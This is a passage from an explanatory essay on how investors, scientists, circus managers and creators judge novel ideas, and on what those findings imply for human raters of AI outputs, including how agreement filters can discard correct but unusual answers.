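Reviewers can also disagree about whether an idea is novel. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) describes a paper for which half the reviewers assessed the novelty of the method, the other half assessed the novelty of the application, and the two groups reached opposite conclusions.

### Whether to treat disagreement as a warning

In the last of their five studies, Johnson and Proudfoot showed 401 investors a graph of how experts and colleagues had supposedly rated a product. The average rating was always the same, but the ratings were close together for some investors and far apart for others. Erman reports that investors were 18% more likely to say they would invest when the ratings were close together. If novel ideas cause more disagreement, this reaction puts them at a disadvantage even when nobody dislikes novelty. A rule that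 keeps only items evaluators agree on, such as a filter on ratings of AI outputs, could have the same effect.

The investors weren't necessarily wrong. Suppose four reviewers tell Ruth their impressions of a product, and these average 8. If each impression has an error variance of 1, the average has an error variance of 0.25, and her best estimate is 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4. If the reviewers disagree so widely that an error variance of 4 per impression seems more likely, her estimate should be 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. But if the impressions average 2, the same disagreement should raise her estimate from 2.6 to 3.5. Disagreement should make her less enthusiastic about a product with good reviews and less dismissive of one with bad reviews.

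Decisions about research papers follow this pattern. Among the 23,444 papers analysed in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), those with high or borderline scores were less likely to be accepted when reviewers disagreed, while those with low scores were more likely to be accepted. The correlations were weak, and a low-scoring paper that divides reviewers is also more likely to have a supporter who will argue for it.

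Treating disagreement as a warning is a mistake when an evaluator counts the same doubt twice. Ruth might lower her estimate for the freezing bin because it is new, then lower it again because her colleagues disagree, even though they disagree only because it is new. She could also misread the disagreement if some colleagues are using a poor comparison. Johnson, a former army officer, describes a method he helped develop for finding roadside bombs in Afghanistan, which required soldiers to leave their vehicles. Some soldiers thought it was brilliant, while others, thinking of their experience in Iraq, told him he wouldn't last two weeks. Averaging their opinions would have been less useful than asking whether experience in Iraq applied to Afghanistan.

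Some experts prefer ideas that divide opinion. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked 313 biomedical scientists who had received grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to rank research proposals for funding, four at a time. The proposals had real titles and abstracts, but the researchers made up the 30 reviewer scores for each and assigned them at random, so a link between scores and choices couldn't come from the quality of the proposals.

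The scientists cared most about the average score. Raising a proposal's average by one standard deviation increased the chance that they would choose it by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. But with the average held constant, raising the variance by one standard deviation also increased that chance, by 1.8 points. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower on a nine-point scale in return for one more unit of variance. For example, two of the proposals each had an average of 6.3, with variances of 3.3 and 9.5. Ranking by average alone, as the NIH largely does, would put both near the middle. The scientists' preferences would put the more divisive one at the 63rd percentile and the other at the 44th.

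Scientists whose research was closer to a proposal's topic more strongly preferred proposals that people disagreed about, while those furthest from it had almost no such preference. This link was clear only among participants who said they always read the abstracts, so understanding a proposal may make people worry less about disagreement over it.

Budgets also affected which proposals scientists chose. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists chose four proposals out of ten and then had to give one up. They tended to drop one that reviewers had disagreed about more than they had about the proposals that were kept. When the scientists could add a fifth proposal instead, reviewers' disagreement made no clear difference to their choice.

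The scientists and the investors may have reacted differently because they had different aims. Someone who funds science in the hope of a few breakthroughs can accept many failures, and may prefer a proposal with some passionate supporters to one that everybody finds adequate. An investor may care more about avoiding a loss. But no real money depended on the scientists' choices, only about 9% of those contacted completed the experiments, and the preference was small. The scientists also saw how much reviewers disagreed, not how novel each proposal was, so the result doesn't show that they favoured novelty.

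Whether they were right to favour disagreement depends on what such proposals go on to achieve. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested this with 10,625 papers that a computer-science conference had rejected, using later citations as the outcome. Picking the rejected papers with the highest average scores worked better than picking at random. Picking those with the most varied scores, or those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, had no clear advantage over picking at random.

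These results support the scientists' emphasis on the average and give little reason to seek out or avoid disagreement. But an earlier analysis of the same conference by Xie and colleagues found that rejected papers with more disagreement received more citations. Wang's main results also cover only two years of citations and compare average ranks, so they could miss a few papers that take a decade to prove important.

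## Managers, creators and lay people as forecasters of novel ideas

In *Balancing on the Creative Highwire*, Justin Berg (2016) collected forecasts for new circus acts and compared them with how audiences responded. He reports that creators predicted the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did, but not the success of their own.

### The circus study

Circuses suit this question because performers usually create the acts and managers decide which ones go into a show (Lee, 2016). Berg worked with a former creative director of Cirque du Soleil and a veteran circus artist to collect more than 150 videos of acts from around the world.

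The forecasters were 339 circus professionals from 43 countries (177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs) and 150 lay people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, each forecaster watched 10 videos picked at random from a pool of 100 and, after each one, estimated what percentage of the general public would like the video, share it and go to see the performance.

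In a separate survey, 13,248 members of the public each watched one random video. They rated their enjoyment from 1 to 7 and could share the video by email or on social media. They also learned that they had earned a small cash bonus and could give any amount of it to the performers.

If these viewers divided evenly among the videos, each act had roughly 90 to 130 of them. That is enough to measure average enjoyment fairly well, but sharing is harder to measure precisely. If 10% of an act's viewers shared it, the standard error would be about three percentage points, so chance could easily reverse the ranking of two acts with similar figures. This noise makes everyone's forecasts look less accurate, but it shouldn't favour creators over managers.

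A forecast can also be accurate in more than one sense. Suppose a manager and a performer each predict how many viewers will like three acts:

| Act | Viewers who liked it | Manager's forecast | Performer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clown | 30% | 45% | 50% |
| Juggler | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Novel act | 70% | 50% | 90% |

The manager's forecasts are closer on average, off by 15 points compared with the performer's 20. But the performer has ranked the acts correctly and would book the novel one, while the manager would book the juggler. The ranking matters more for choosing acts, and it is also easier to check, because a percentage can't be subtracted from an enjoyment rating until one is converted to the other's scale.

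In Berg's study, creators were more accurate than managers and lay people when judging other people's acts. People who worked as both creators and managers scored between those two groups. Managers did no better than lay people, and Henrich Greve, the editor of the journal that published the study, notes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* that lay people beat managers on one measure of accuracy.

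Much of the creators' advantage came from novel acts. Managers tended to undervalue acts that departed from conventional circus art, according to Louise Lee. This finding is more informative than the low scores medical researchers gave to novel proposals, because the audience's reactions show whether the managers' forecasts were too low. If managers underrated the novel acts as a whole, including the ones that flopped, they erred systematically rather than just being careful, as Ruth was with the freezing bin.

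Berg said in a Stanford podcast interview with Abrahams (2021) that some novel acts flopped while others were the most successful in the study, and that creators were better at forecasting these hits. Forecasts of the hits alone are weaker evidence of forecasting skill, because even careful forecasters underrate hits and someone enthusiastic about everything new will do well on them. The same person would do badly on the novel flops, so a fair comparison has to include both.

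### Online viewers and ticket buyers

A manager could be poor at predicting clicks on free videos and still be good at putting a show together. People who watch a free video at home differ from people who pay to sit in a circus tent, so managers may know a good deal about ticket buyers that didn't help them here. They also have to consider whether an act fits the rest of a show, whether a performer can repeat it every night and what it costs to stage.

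Berg's design partly addresses this objection. The forecasters had to predict how the general public would respond, so a manager who was thinking of regular circus-goers was answering a different question. Viewers also supported acts with real money from a bonus, which is better evidence that they liked an act than a high rating. Still, the bonus was small and unexpected, and giving some of it away is only a rough guide to buying a ticket. The study is good evidence about who can predict online viewers' reactions, but it doesn't show whether the same people would best predict box-office sales.

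### Creators and their own ideas

Creators overestimated how well their own acts would do, and managers forecast those acts' success more accurately than the creators did. In his talk *Six Ways to be an 'Original'* (2017), Adam Grant, Berg's former adviser, puts the creators' error at two places in a set of ten, so a performer whose act deserved sixth place would typically have ranked it fourth.

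Researchers have found similar overrating outside the circus. Kim and Newman (2025), in *The Creative Endowment Effect*, had pairs of people review the same ideas and rewarded them for submitting only good ones. People submitted more ideas of lower quality when choosing among their own than when choosing among somebody else's. Telling them about this tendency didn't get rid of it, but they became more selective when they returned to their ideas after several months.

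*Creativity: Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Selection of Creative Ideas* found no difference between how well people picked the most creative of their own ideas and how well someone else did. Each participant thought of six ways to solve a social problem and picked the one they considered most creative, while another person picked from the same six. This result is compatible with creators overrating their own ideas, because someone who overrates all six by the same amount can still pick out the best one, even though she will submit too many of them.

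Creators may overrate how well their ideas will work more than how new they are. Kilgour, Koslow and O'Connor (2020), in *Why Do Great Creative Ideas Get Rejected?*, gave 49 advertising creatives and 65 account executives a one-page brief for a household brand's campaign. They found that originality was fairly easy to recognise and accept, but participants rated their own ideas as more appropriate than outside judges did.

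In one experiment, undergraduates systematically underestimated how original their own ideas were (Advisory Board, 2020). The 61 students listed uses for ten household items, such as a bucket and a shoelace, and estimated what percentage of their peers would think of each use, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

Kilgour and colleagues suggest that outside judges may misjudge whether an idea is appropriate because they haven't seen how its creator arrived at it. When judges and creators disagree, the judges could therefore be wrong, and a study that compares only the two groups' ratings can't show which group is right. The circus study also measured an outcome, and the outsiders' ratings were closer to it than the creators' were.

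Past success can also mislead creators about other people's work. Berg found that their advantage over managers was weaker when their own poor ideas had previously succeeded in the marketplace. Greve suspects overconfidence and describes the problem as one of strong track records in general. But overconfidence should follow success with good ideas too, and the published summary singles out success with poor ones. That fits better with performers having learned the wrong lesson. For example, an acrobat whose dull act sold well because a famous clown was on the same bill might conclude that audiences like dull acts.

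### Why creators might forecast better

Berg's explanation is that creating an act takes both divergent thinking (searching for possibilities) and convergent thinking (narrowing them down), whereas a manager sees only the finished act and immediately compares it with past successes. Berg thinks lay people also rely too heavily on conventional models of success, but that creators' practice at searching for new combinations helps them see how an unfamiliar act might please an audience.

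Grant puts more blame on experience. His example is the sitcom *Seinfeld*, which NBC executives turned down because its plots made little sense and its characters weren't likeable. The executive who backed it worked in variety shows and specials and did not have years of sitcom successes to compare it with. But lay people did about as well as the managers and worse than the creators. If experience were the main problem, they should have clearly beaten the managers, and probably the creators too.

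The same result counts against Berg's conclusion that people's ability to forecast the success of new ideas is likely to fall, or at best stay the same, as they learn more about their field. The creators forecast better than the lay people, and presumably knew far more about circus. A safer conclusion is that knowledge doesn't help unless people also keep producing ideas.

Grant also points out that a manager who backs a flop may damage her career, while nobody finds out about a hit she rejected. This is a good reason to expect managers to choose cautiously, but the circus managers only made forecasts and didn't have to book any acts. Incentives could explain the results only if managers who are used to choosing cautiously also forecast cautiously, much as decision-makers' economic mindset might carry over into their creativity ratings.

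A more serious problem is that the jobs were not randomly assigned. Most of the managers had once been creators, according to Louise Lee, so they cannot have done worse just because they had never made an act. Berg takes this as a sign that managing undermines taste. But performers who become managers may differ from those who keep performing. They may have always preferred conventional acts, or they may be older and less familiar with what audiences now enjoy.

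Berg's explanation predicts the middling accuracy of people with both jobs, since they still create acts but spend less time on it. The same result would also appear if performers with slightly more conventional tastes were more likely to take on some management. Only 42 people had both jobs, so their average is less certain than those of the larger groups. Collecting forecasts from the same performers before and after a promotion would be a much better test, though it would take years.

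It is also unclear how much evaluating ideas gets in the way of producing them. In *Crowding-Out or Crowding-In?*, Schnier, Raasch and Schweisfurth analysed 185,681 ideas that employees of a large manufacturer submitted through its suggestion system. Employees were about three times as likely to submit an idea of their own on a day when they evaluated someone else's as on the day before, and the effect lasted about two weeks. The researchers think evaluators came across unfamiliar problems and combined them with what they already knew.

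That fits poorly with the view that evaluating ideas leaves people stuck in convergent thinking. Berg could answer that these evaluators were not purely managers, since the firm encouraged everyone to contribute ideas. He could also point out that the ideas they submitted after evaluating were 19% more valuable than their other ideas but no more novel, and that his explanation is about recognising novelty.

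Divergent and convergent thinking may not work against each other. To Vima describes a study in which 137 British undergraduates listed unusual uses for a pen and an egg carton, then looked for single words that linked three others, such as "soap" for "opera", "dish" and "hand". Students who did better at the divergent task also tended to do better at the convergent one. This fits with Berg's view that creators use both. But forecasting an audience's reaction is a different skill from solving a word puzzle, which has one correct answer that a person can recognise immediately.

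### The laboratory test

Because people weren't randomly assigned to their circus jobs, Berg also ran an experiment in which he assigned the roles himself. The "creators" generated ideas for new products, and the "managers" described criteria for evaluating such ideas. Everyone then ranked the same four products by how successful they thought each would be with consumers. Berg had already tested the products on consumers, so he knew the correct ranking. The best product was also highly novel, and creators were significantly more likely than managers to rank it first.

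In an early abstract, Berg wrote that the experiment provided causal evidence for the proposed mechanism, the creator role's emphasis on divergent thinking. In the published abstract, he wrote only that the creators' advantage "may be tied to" the role's emphasis on both divergent and convergent thinking.

Random assignment shows that the two tasks led people to rank the products differently, but not that the same process explains differences between real performers and real managers, whose roles last for years. Generating ideas may have helped the creators, or listing criteria may have made the managers worse at ranking. Only a comparison with people who had done neither task would distinguish these explanations.

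The choice of products is also a problem. The best one was highly novel, so anyone who leaned towards novelty had a good chance of ranking it first without being any better at forecasting. For example, 100 creators and 100 managers might rank two sets of products, one in which a novel product is best and one in which a familiar product is best. If 60 creators get the novel set right and 20 get the familiar set right, while 40 managers get each set right, both groups give 80 correct answers. An experiment with only the novel set would make the creators look much better.

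Creators may well expect too much from novelty, as those in *The Originality Ostrich Effect* did. However, they were judging their own ideas, and people may be more sceptical of a stranger's.

The circus study partly addresses this objection, because its acts ranged from conventional to novel and some of the novel ones flopped. A performer who rated everything new highly would have been less accurate on the flops. Favouring novelty could still have improved accuracy overall if most people's forecasts for novel acts were too low. In that case, creators' forecasts would be better, but creators wouldn't necessarily be good at predicting which novel acts would succeed.

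The experiment also had only one best product. Adding participants can make us more certain that creators favoured that product, but not that they would favour the best product in another set. The circus study is much stronger in this respect because it used 100 videos.

Grant describes the experiment differently, saying that managers who brainstormed for five minutes became as good at judging new ideas as the creators' peers were. According to Louise Lee, Berg assigned participants to be managers or creators, so the result doesn't show that five minutes of brainstorming would improve an experienced circus manager's judgment. Grant advises brainstorming before judging, but about something unrelated, because people who brainstorm about the same subject may become too attached to their own ideas. People who rate AI outputs could likewise try a task themselves before judging answers to it, though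 this is an inference that Berg didn't test.

### Later tests with investors and innovation managers

No direct replication of the circus study appears to have been published. The closest later test is *How Decision-Making Roles and Time Pressure Shape the Success of Product Innovation*, a project by the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions and two universities. The researchers took product ideas from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in May 2023, before anyone knew which projects would succeed. They asked 400 innovation managers from large companies to evaluate the ideas for a fictional company and then choose one of three. Another 200 people, recruited online as consumers, did the same.

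The consumers predicted which ideas would succeed better than the managers did, whereas in the circus study managers roughly matched the public. NIM suggests that the managers thought too much about corporate criteria and too little about what consumers want. But the task may have called for corporate criteria, since a company may reasonably pass over a gadget that delights a few thousand Kickstarter backers if the product is too small or too costly for it. The final choice was also among only three ideas, so one surprising project could have strongly affected the result.

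NIM's researchers also varied how responsible the managers felt for the product's success, assigning some to be "selectors", with high responsibility, and others to be "seekers", with low responsibility. Selectors were better at identifying ideas with strong market potential. When they had enough time, they also gave more weight to novelty early in the evaluation, although novelty seemed to matter less to the final choice. Being responsible for a decision therefore doesn't always make people worse at judging new products. The study didn't include creators, so it can't show whether producing ideas improves forecasts.

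Hooshangi and Loewenstein (2018), in *The Impact of Idea Generation and Potential Appropriation on Entrepreneurship*, did study people who had produced business ideas, and their results are the hardest to reconcile with Berg's. These people were overconfident about the value of their own ideas, as one would expect. But they were underconfident about other people's ideas and too reluctant to invest in them, even when those ideas didn't compete with their own. Entrepreneurial experience made both errors worse.

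If producing ideas makes people more open to other people's, this shouldn't have happened. The results can still fit the circus study, because Hooshangi and Loewenstein studied how highly people valued ideas, and a person can undervalue every idea while ranking them correctly. The performer in the earlier table would still have ranked the acts correctly if she had taken 40 points off each forecast. Investors may also have wanted to pursue their own ideas, while the performers had nothing to gain by marking down a rival's act on a survey. No direct evidence supports either explanation. Researchers could test both by asking the same people to forecast, rank and invest in a mixture of novel and familiar ideas.

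### Picking the best of one's own early ideas

Performers and inventors also have to forecast when they decide which rough idea to develop, long before a manager sees anything. *When silver is gold* (Berg, 2019) reports five experiments on this choice. Participants ranked their initial ideas by how creative they thought each could become, then developed them into final ones. PsyBlog's *Why The Ideas We Overlook Are Often The Most Creative* (2026) describes one of the tasks, which was to stop people from falling asleep in self-driving cars. Participants proposed three solutions and ranked them, and experts and consumers judged the creativity of the developed versions.

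People tended to rank their most promising idea too low. This would happen even without bias, because nobody can rank the best idea too high. A participant who ordered three ideas at random would rank the best one second on average. It is more telling that the idea people ranked second tended to turn out best. If the rankings had been guesses, the first and second ideas would have been best equally often, and if they had been even slightly informative, the first should have been best more often.

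Berg calls this myopia. He told Abrahams that an idea that arrives fully formed is easy to get excited about, while a vaguer one may turn out better after more work. In the experiments, people were better at identifying their best initial idea when they thought about the ideas more abstractly. Effort could also be part of the explanation, since people who thought their favourite was nearly finished may have done less to improve it. The ranking would then have affected the outcome it was meant to predict. Having a different person develop each idea would help rule this out.

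The outcome here was also rated creativity, whereas the circus study measured what an audience liked, shared and paid for.

Berg advises developing at least two ideas until they are fairly mature before choosing between them. ZME Science adds that people with time for both should pick a safer idea and a riskier one and start with the riskier, so that the safe idea doesn't anchor their thinking. Those short of time should choose the more concrete idea, because it will reach its potential sooner.

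## What the experiments predict for people who rate AI outputs

None of the experiments on bias or creative forecasting studied people who rate AI outputs for a living. Whether the same mechanisms would affect these raters depends partly on how they do their job. Leaked guides, a union survey and the documentation of public datasets describe this work in some detail.

### How raters worked in 2025 and 2026

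AI companies hire many of their raters through outside contractors. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand of these raters, according to *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Some are specialists: Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes companies that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. Others earn far less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour among the 160 American data workers who answered its 2025 survey.

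Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, uses leaked OpenAI guides to describe the task. Contractors read a real user's request, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, set a similar task for a public dataset from Nvidia. More than 6,400 people took part, and three to five of them compared each pair of answers. They could rate either answer slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid, but they could not rate the two as equally good. They explained each choice in a sentence or two.

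The time per judgement varies widely. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to train reward models, took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. A Google rater told the Guardian that she had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, in an article reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, experts spent over an hour per comparison on average. In the union survey, 69% of respondents had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. The survey spread through social media and workers' networks, so unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer it.

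Raters also receive different amounts of guidance. Wang and colleagues' raters had detailed guidelines, and those who judged code checked whether it followed established coding styles. The 3,603 people who gave preferences for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) followed their own opinions.

Raters can often check only part of an answer. Wang and colleagues let their raters search the web but not use AI tools, and OpenAI's contractors face a similar ban on AI. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to approve, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who can't follow an unusual proof may therefore judge its layout and tone instead.

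A few ratings don't reflect the rater's real preference. One contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices weaken a preference in the overall ratings but don't create one. If 60% of careful raters prefer the standard answer and a tenth of all raters choose at random, the standard answer's share falls only to 59%.

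### A prediction from each mechanism

The predictions below are inferences from experiments on products, household objects and circus acts. To see how the predictions differ, suppose that a rater named Amina compares two correct answers to the question "What do the first 100 odd numbers add up to?" The standard answer pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last and so on. Each of the 50 pairs adds up to 200, so the total is 10,000. The unusual answer starts with one dot and adds three more in an L-shape to make a two-by-two square, then five more to make a three-by-three square. Continuing through the first 100 odd numbers makes a 100-by-100 square, which has 10,000 dots.

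If uncertainty makes raters penalize unusual answers, Amina should mark down the dots more when she can't tell whether the method works, or when her instructions emphasize a single best answer, as the one-solution essay did in 2012. The penalty should disappear once she knows that both methods are valid. If raters who know this still prefer pairing by the same margin, doubt about correctness doesn't explain their preference.

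This test can separate bias from caution only if it also includes wrong answers. As with Ruth and the freezing bin, caution would make raters score the wrong answers too high, while bias would lower the scores of right and wrong answers alike.

Another way to separate the two explanations is to make raters uncertain about something else, such as whether they will win a bonus. If Mueller and colleagues are right, these raters should mark down unusual answers even when they know the answers are correct, which reasonable caution would not lead them to do. Many paid raters already live with this kind of uncertainty. In the union survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% were paid for such time.

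Habit should affect people who have practised the standard method. If Amina spent her school years pairing numbers, pairing may come to mind first and pull her towards the answer that uses it, even though she knows the dots work. In the mouse-tracking experiments, people overcame this pull within seconds, so it should change her verdict mainly when she is in a hurry. The pull should disappear with made-up puzzles that nobody has practised solving, as it did with the imaginary Driftron. If people who never learned to pair numbers mark down the dots just as much, habit can't explain the lower ratings.

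Familiarity should work much faster. In Greul and colleagues' randomised study, a single earlier reading raised an idea's rating. A rater who has just judged 50 proofs that use dots should therefore score the next dot proof higher than a rater who has just judged 50 proofs that use algebra. The advantage should disappear if raters see both styles equally often. The company could easily test this, because it decides which answers each rater sees.

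The effect could also reverse. The medical researchers who knew most about a proposal's topic gave it lower scores, possibly because they noticed more faults. OpenAI's contractors who review colleagues' work learn to look for signs of AI writing, such as repetitive words and too many dashes. They may well come to dislike a style because they have seen it so often.

Berg's explanation of the circus results implies that people who only grade answers should miss good unusual ones more often than people who try the task first. OpenAI's contractors start by summarising the request. That is closer to describing criteria, as the "managers" did in Berg's laboratory experiment, than to generating ideas. The difference between people who only grade and people who try the task first should disappear when raters have an answer key. It might reverse if people who try the task first become attached to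 their own method, which will usually be the standard one.

As with Berg's product rankings, a fair test needs both correct and incorrect unusual answers. Otherwise, people who tried the task themselves before rating could look more accurate when they were only more lenient.

If people prefer moderate novelty, raters should reward small departures from the standard answer and penalize large ones. Amina might enjoy the dots, which are surprising but easy to follow, and dislike a correct answer that takes three pages of calculus to reach 10,000. If habit or familiarity were the main influence, even the dots should lose points, so a bonus for them would suggest that neither is. Novelty should earn no bonus where convention is part of the task. For example, a coder who names variables in an original way breaks the established styles that Wang and colleagues asked their raters to look for.

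### How agreement filters treat unusual answers

Even a modest difference in how raters treat two kinds of answer can become a large one when a developer keeps only answers that nearly everyone accepts. Suppose ten raters judge each answer independently, and the developer keeps it if at least eight accept it. If each rater accepts an answer with probability p, the chance that exactly k of the ten accept it is

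C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of ten. For a correct standard answer with p = 0.9, the chances of eight, nine and ten acceptances are 19.4%, 38.7% and 34.9%, which add up to 93%. For a correct unusual answer with p = 0.6, they are 12.1%, 4.0% and 0.6%, or 17% in total. The following table adds wrong answers, which each rater accepts half the time, and a looser rule. All the probabilities are invented.

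| Answer | Chance that each rater accepts it | Kept if at least 8 of 10 accept | Kept if at least 6 of 10 accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and standard | 0.9 | 93% | 99.8% |
| Correct and unusual | 0.6 | 17% | 63% |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 5% | 38% |

If 10% of all correct answers were unusual, only about 2% of the correct answers that pass the strict rule would be unusual. The looser rule keeps many of the unusual correct answers but also accepts seven times as many wrong answers as the strict rule. A developer with no other way to detect mistakes might reasonably prefer the strict rule.

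The 17% depends on every unusual answer having the same chance of acceptance. If raters accept half of the unusual answers with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but the strict rule keeps 47% of them. The average acceptance rate alone is therefore not enough to work out how much a filter removes.

Real filters on comparisons usually remove disagreement rather than unpopular answers. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings of each pair that were closest together, and dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. Suppose five raters compare the pairing answer with the dots on their scale, which runs from −3 (pairing is much better) to 3 (the dots are much better). If the scores are −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, the average is zero. But the three closest scores are −2, −2 and −1, which average −1.67 and round to −2, so the filter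 turns a tie into a clear win for pairing. The same rule would favour the dots if most raters had preferred them, so it only harms unusual answers that the majority already likes less.

Filtering also makes raters seem to agree more than they did. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports an agreement score of 0.389 for the individual ratings in HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for HelpSteer2's preference data, which had gone through a similar filter. The filter probably accounts for much of the difference, though the two calculations may not cover exactly the same pairs.

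A developer can also remove raters. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the contractor discarded the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. This removes careless raters, but it would also remove someone who reliably recognizes good unusual answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to inconsistent raters and to items that divide raters. Giving less weight to inconsistent raters is safer for unusual answers, at least if "inconsistent" means that they contradict themselves, because a rater who always prefers unusual answers is consistent.

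Projects can choose whether to filter by annotator agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's researchers decided in 2022 not to select workers by agreement, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more heavily filtered dataset. *Omni-Reward* (2025) instead removed 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't reach a consensus.

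### When an answer can be checked

The biggest difference between the experiments and much of what raters judge is that a circus act's success depends on how its audience reacts, while a proof's correctness doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. Ruth's forecast for the freezing bin depends on customers who haven't seen it yet, so some doubt will remain however carefully she studies it, whereas Amina can settle her doubt about the dots by drawing a few squares.

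A rater is also uncertain mostly about the answer itself, rather than about a lottery or a frightening film as in the experiments, so the uncertainty is often a good reason for a lower score. Applying the 2012 results directly to raters would risk mistaking this caution for bias.

A check can replace impressions altogether, as it did for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At one line a second, a person would need more than six months to read it without a break. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct a day after its release.

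The communities had confirmed that the code compiled and that several separately written checkers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one independent checker checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes. A strange method would not have made these checks harder to pass.

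People still had to judge whether the formal statement in Lean really was the Riemann hypothesis. An error in that statement could have led to a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the same one. The checks also don't measure how much the proof explains, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians working out its new ideas. A bias against unusual methods could slow that work, but it can't affect whether the proof is correct.

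Few outputs come with a check this strong, but partial checks can also help raters agree. In *MKA* (2026), which tested AI models on professional tasks, experts decided whether each piece of work met particular factual requirements, such as a computed value or a required field. They agreed 99.8% of the time. In *GDPval*, experts ranked whole pieces of work and agreed 71% of the time, even though they spent over an hour on each comparison. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one measures agreement on single requirements and the other on overall quality, but they suggest that a clear question increases agreement more than extra time does.

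Raters can agree closely on whether an output meets the requirements and still penalize unusual work. A lawyer might solve a client's problem with one clause when the rubric (the list of scoring criteria) asks for three. Every expert would correctly report that two were missing, so comparing their ratings would not reveal that the mistake was in the rubric.

Some tasks have no correct answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of writing an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot are hard to verify. If uncertainty causes a penalty against creative ideas, the penalty should be largest on tasks like this, where developers also depend most on human raters.

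### Cheap changes to the rating procedure

The mechanisms suggest several changes to how companies collect ratings. Most have not been tested as ways to help good but unusual answers, so a company should try them on a small batch before relying on them.

The easiest first step would be an audit. A developer could mix correct and incorrect answers, both unusual and standard, into the normal stream of work and count how many of each kind pass the filter. Some companies already score their raters with quality-control tasks, so they would need to do little more than choose the answers. If the true pass rate for correct unusual answers were 17%, a test with 100 of them would usually estimate it to within about seven percentage points. The audit wouldn't correct a bias, but it would show whether there is one large enough to be worth correcting.

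Developers could also show raters the result of any mechanical check before asking for a preference, and ask about correctness and preference separately. If Amina marked both answers as correct and then preferred pairing, the developer would know her choice was a matter of taste. An "equally good" option would stop a trivial preference from counting as a real one, but hurried raters might choose it to avoid thinking.

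A developer could send answers that divide raters to someone with more time or expertise instead of deleting them. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes a similar process for testing business software, in which at least two graders score work without knowing whether a person or a model produced it, and a third settles disagreements. If agreement is too low, the rubric has to change. The protocol doesn't single out unusual answers, but it treats disagreement as a possible fault in the question rather than in the answer.

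Written reasons would help the third rater, but they take much longer to produce than scores. In the pilot for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), people scored about 90 pairs of programs an hour, but only about six when they had to explain their preferences. At those speeds, one person would need 11 hours to score 1,000 pairs, or 167 hours if they also explained every choice. If 15% of the pairs divided raters, as in *Omni-Reward*, asking for reasons only on those pairs would add 25 hours.

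Better evidence supports replacing rubrics with direct comparisons. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to judge AI-written legal work that the researchers had deliberately produced at three levels of quality. Comparisons recovered the intended order much better than rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150, and took less than half the time. The gap was smaller for individual judgements, where comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time.

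A comparison might also let raters reward a good feature that the rubric's author never thought of. But the legal documents differed in quality, not in how unusual they were, so this benefit is untested. If the bias comes from habit, comparisons could make it worse, because they put the standard answer next to the unusual one.

Asking raters to attempt each task first would be the most direct use of Berg's results, and probably the most expensive change. A company could limit it to a few minutes on a random sample of tasks and check whether those raters became more accurate or only more lenient. Grant's advice to brainstorm about something unrelated, such as uses for a brick, would keep raters from getting attached to their own answers, but it wouldn't teach them anything about the task they are rating.

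## What has been measured when people rate AI outputs

Raters tend to prefer predictable text, at least in one public dataset, HelpSteer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and attribute it partly to the mere exposure effect. People had scored the AI answers in HelpSteer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. To hold correctness fixed, Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness scores.

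To measure typicality, the researchers gave the answers to two base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained on human preferences. Each model assigned a probability to every token (a word or part of a word), and they averaged the logarithms of these probabilities. Without averaging, a long answer would look improbable just because it has more tokens.

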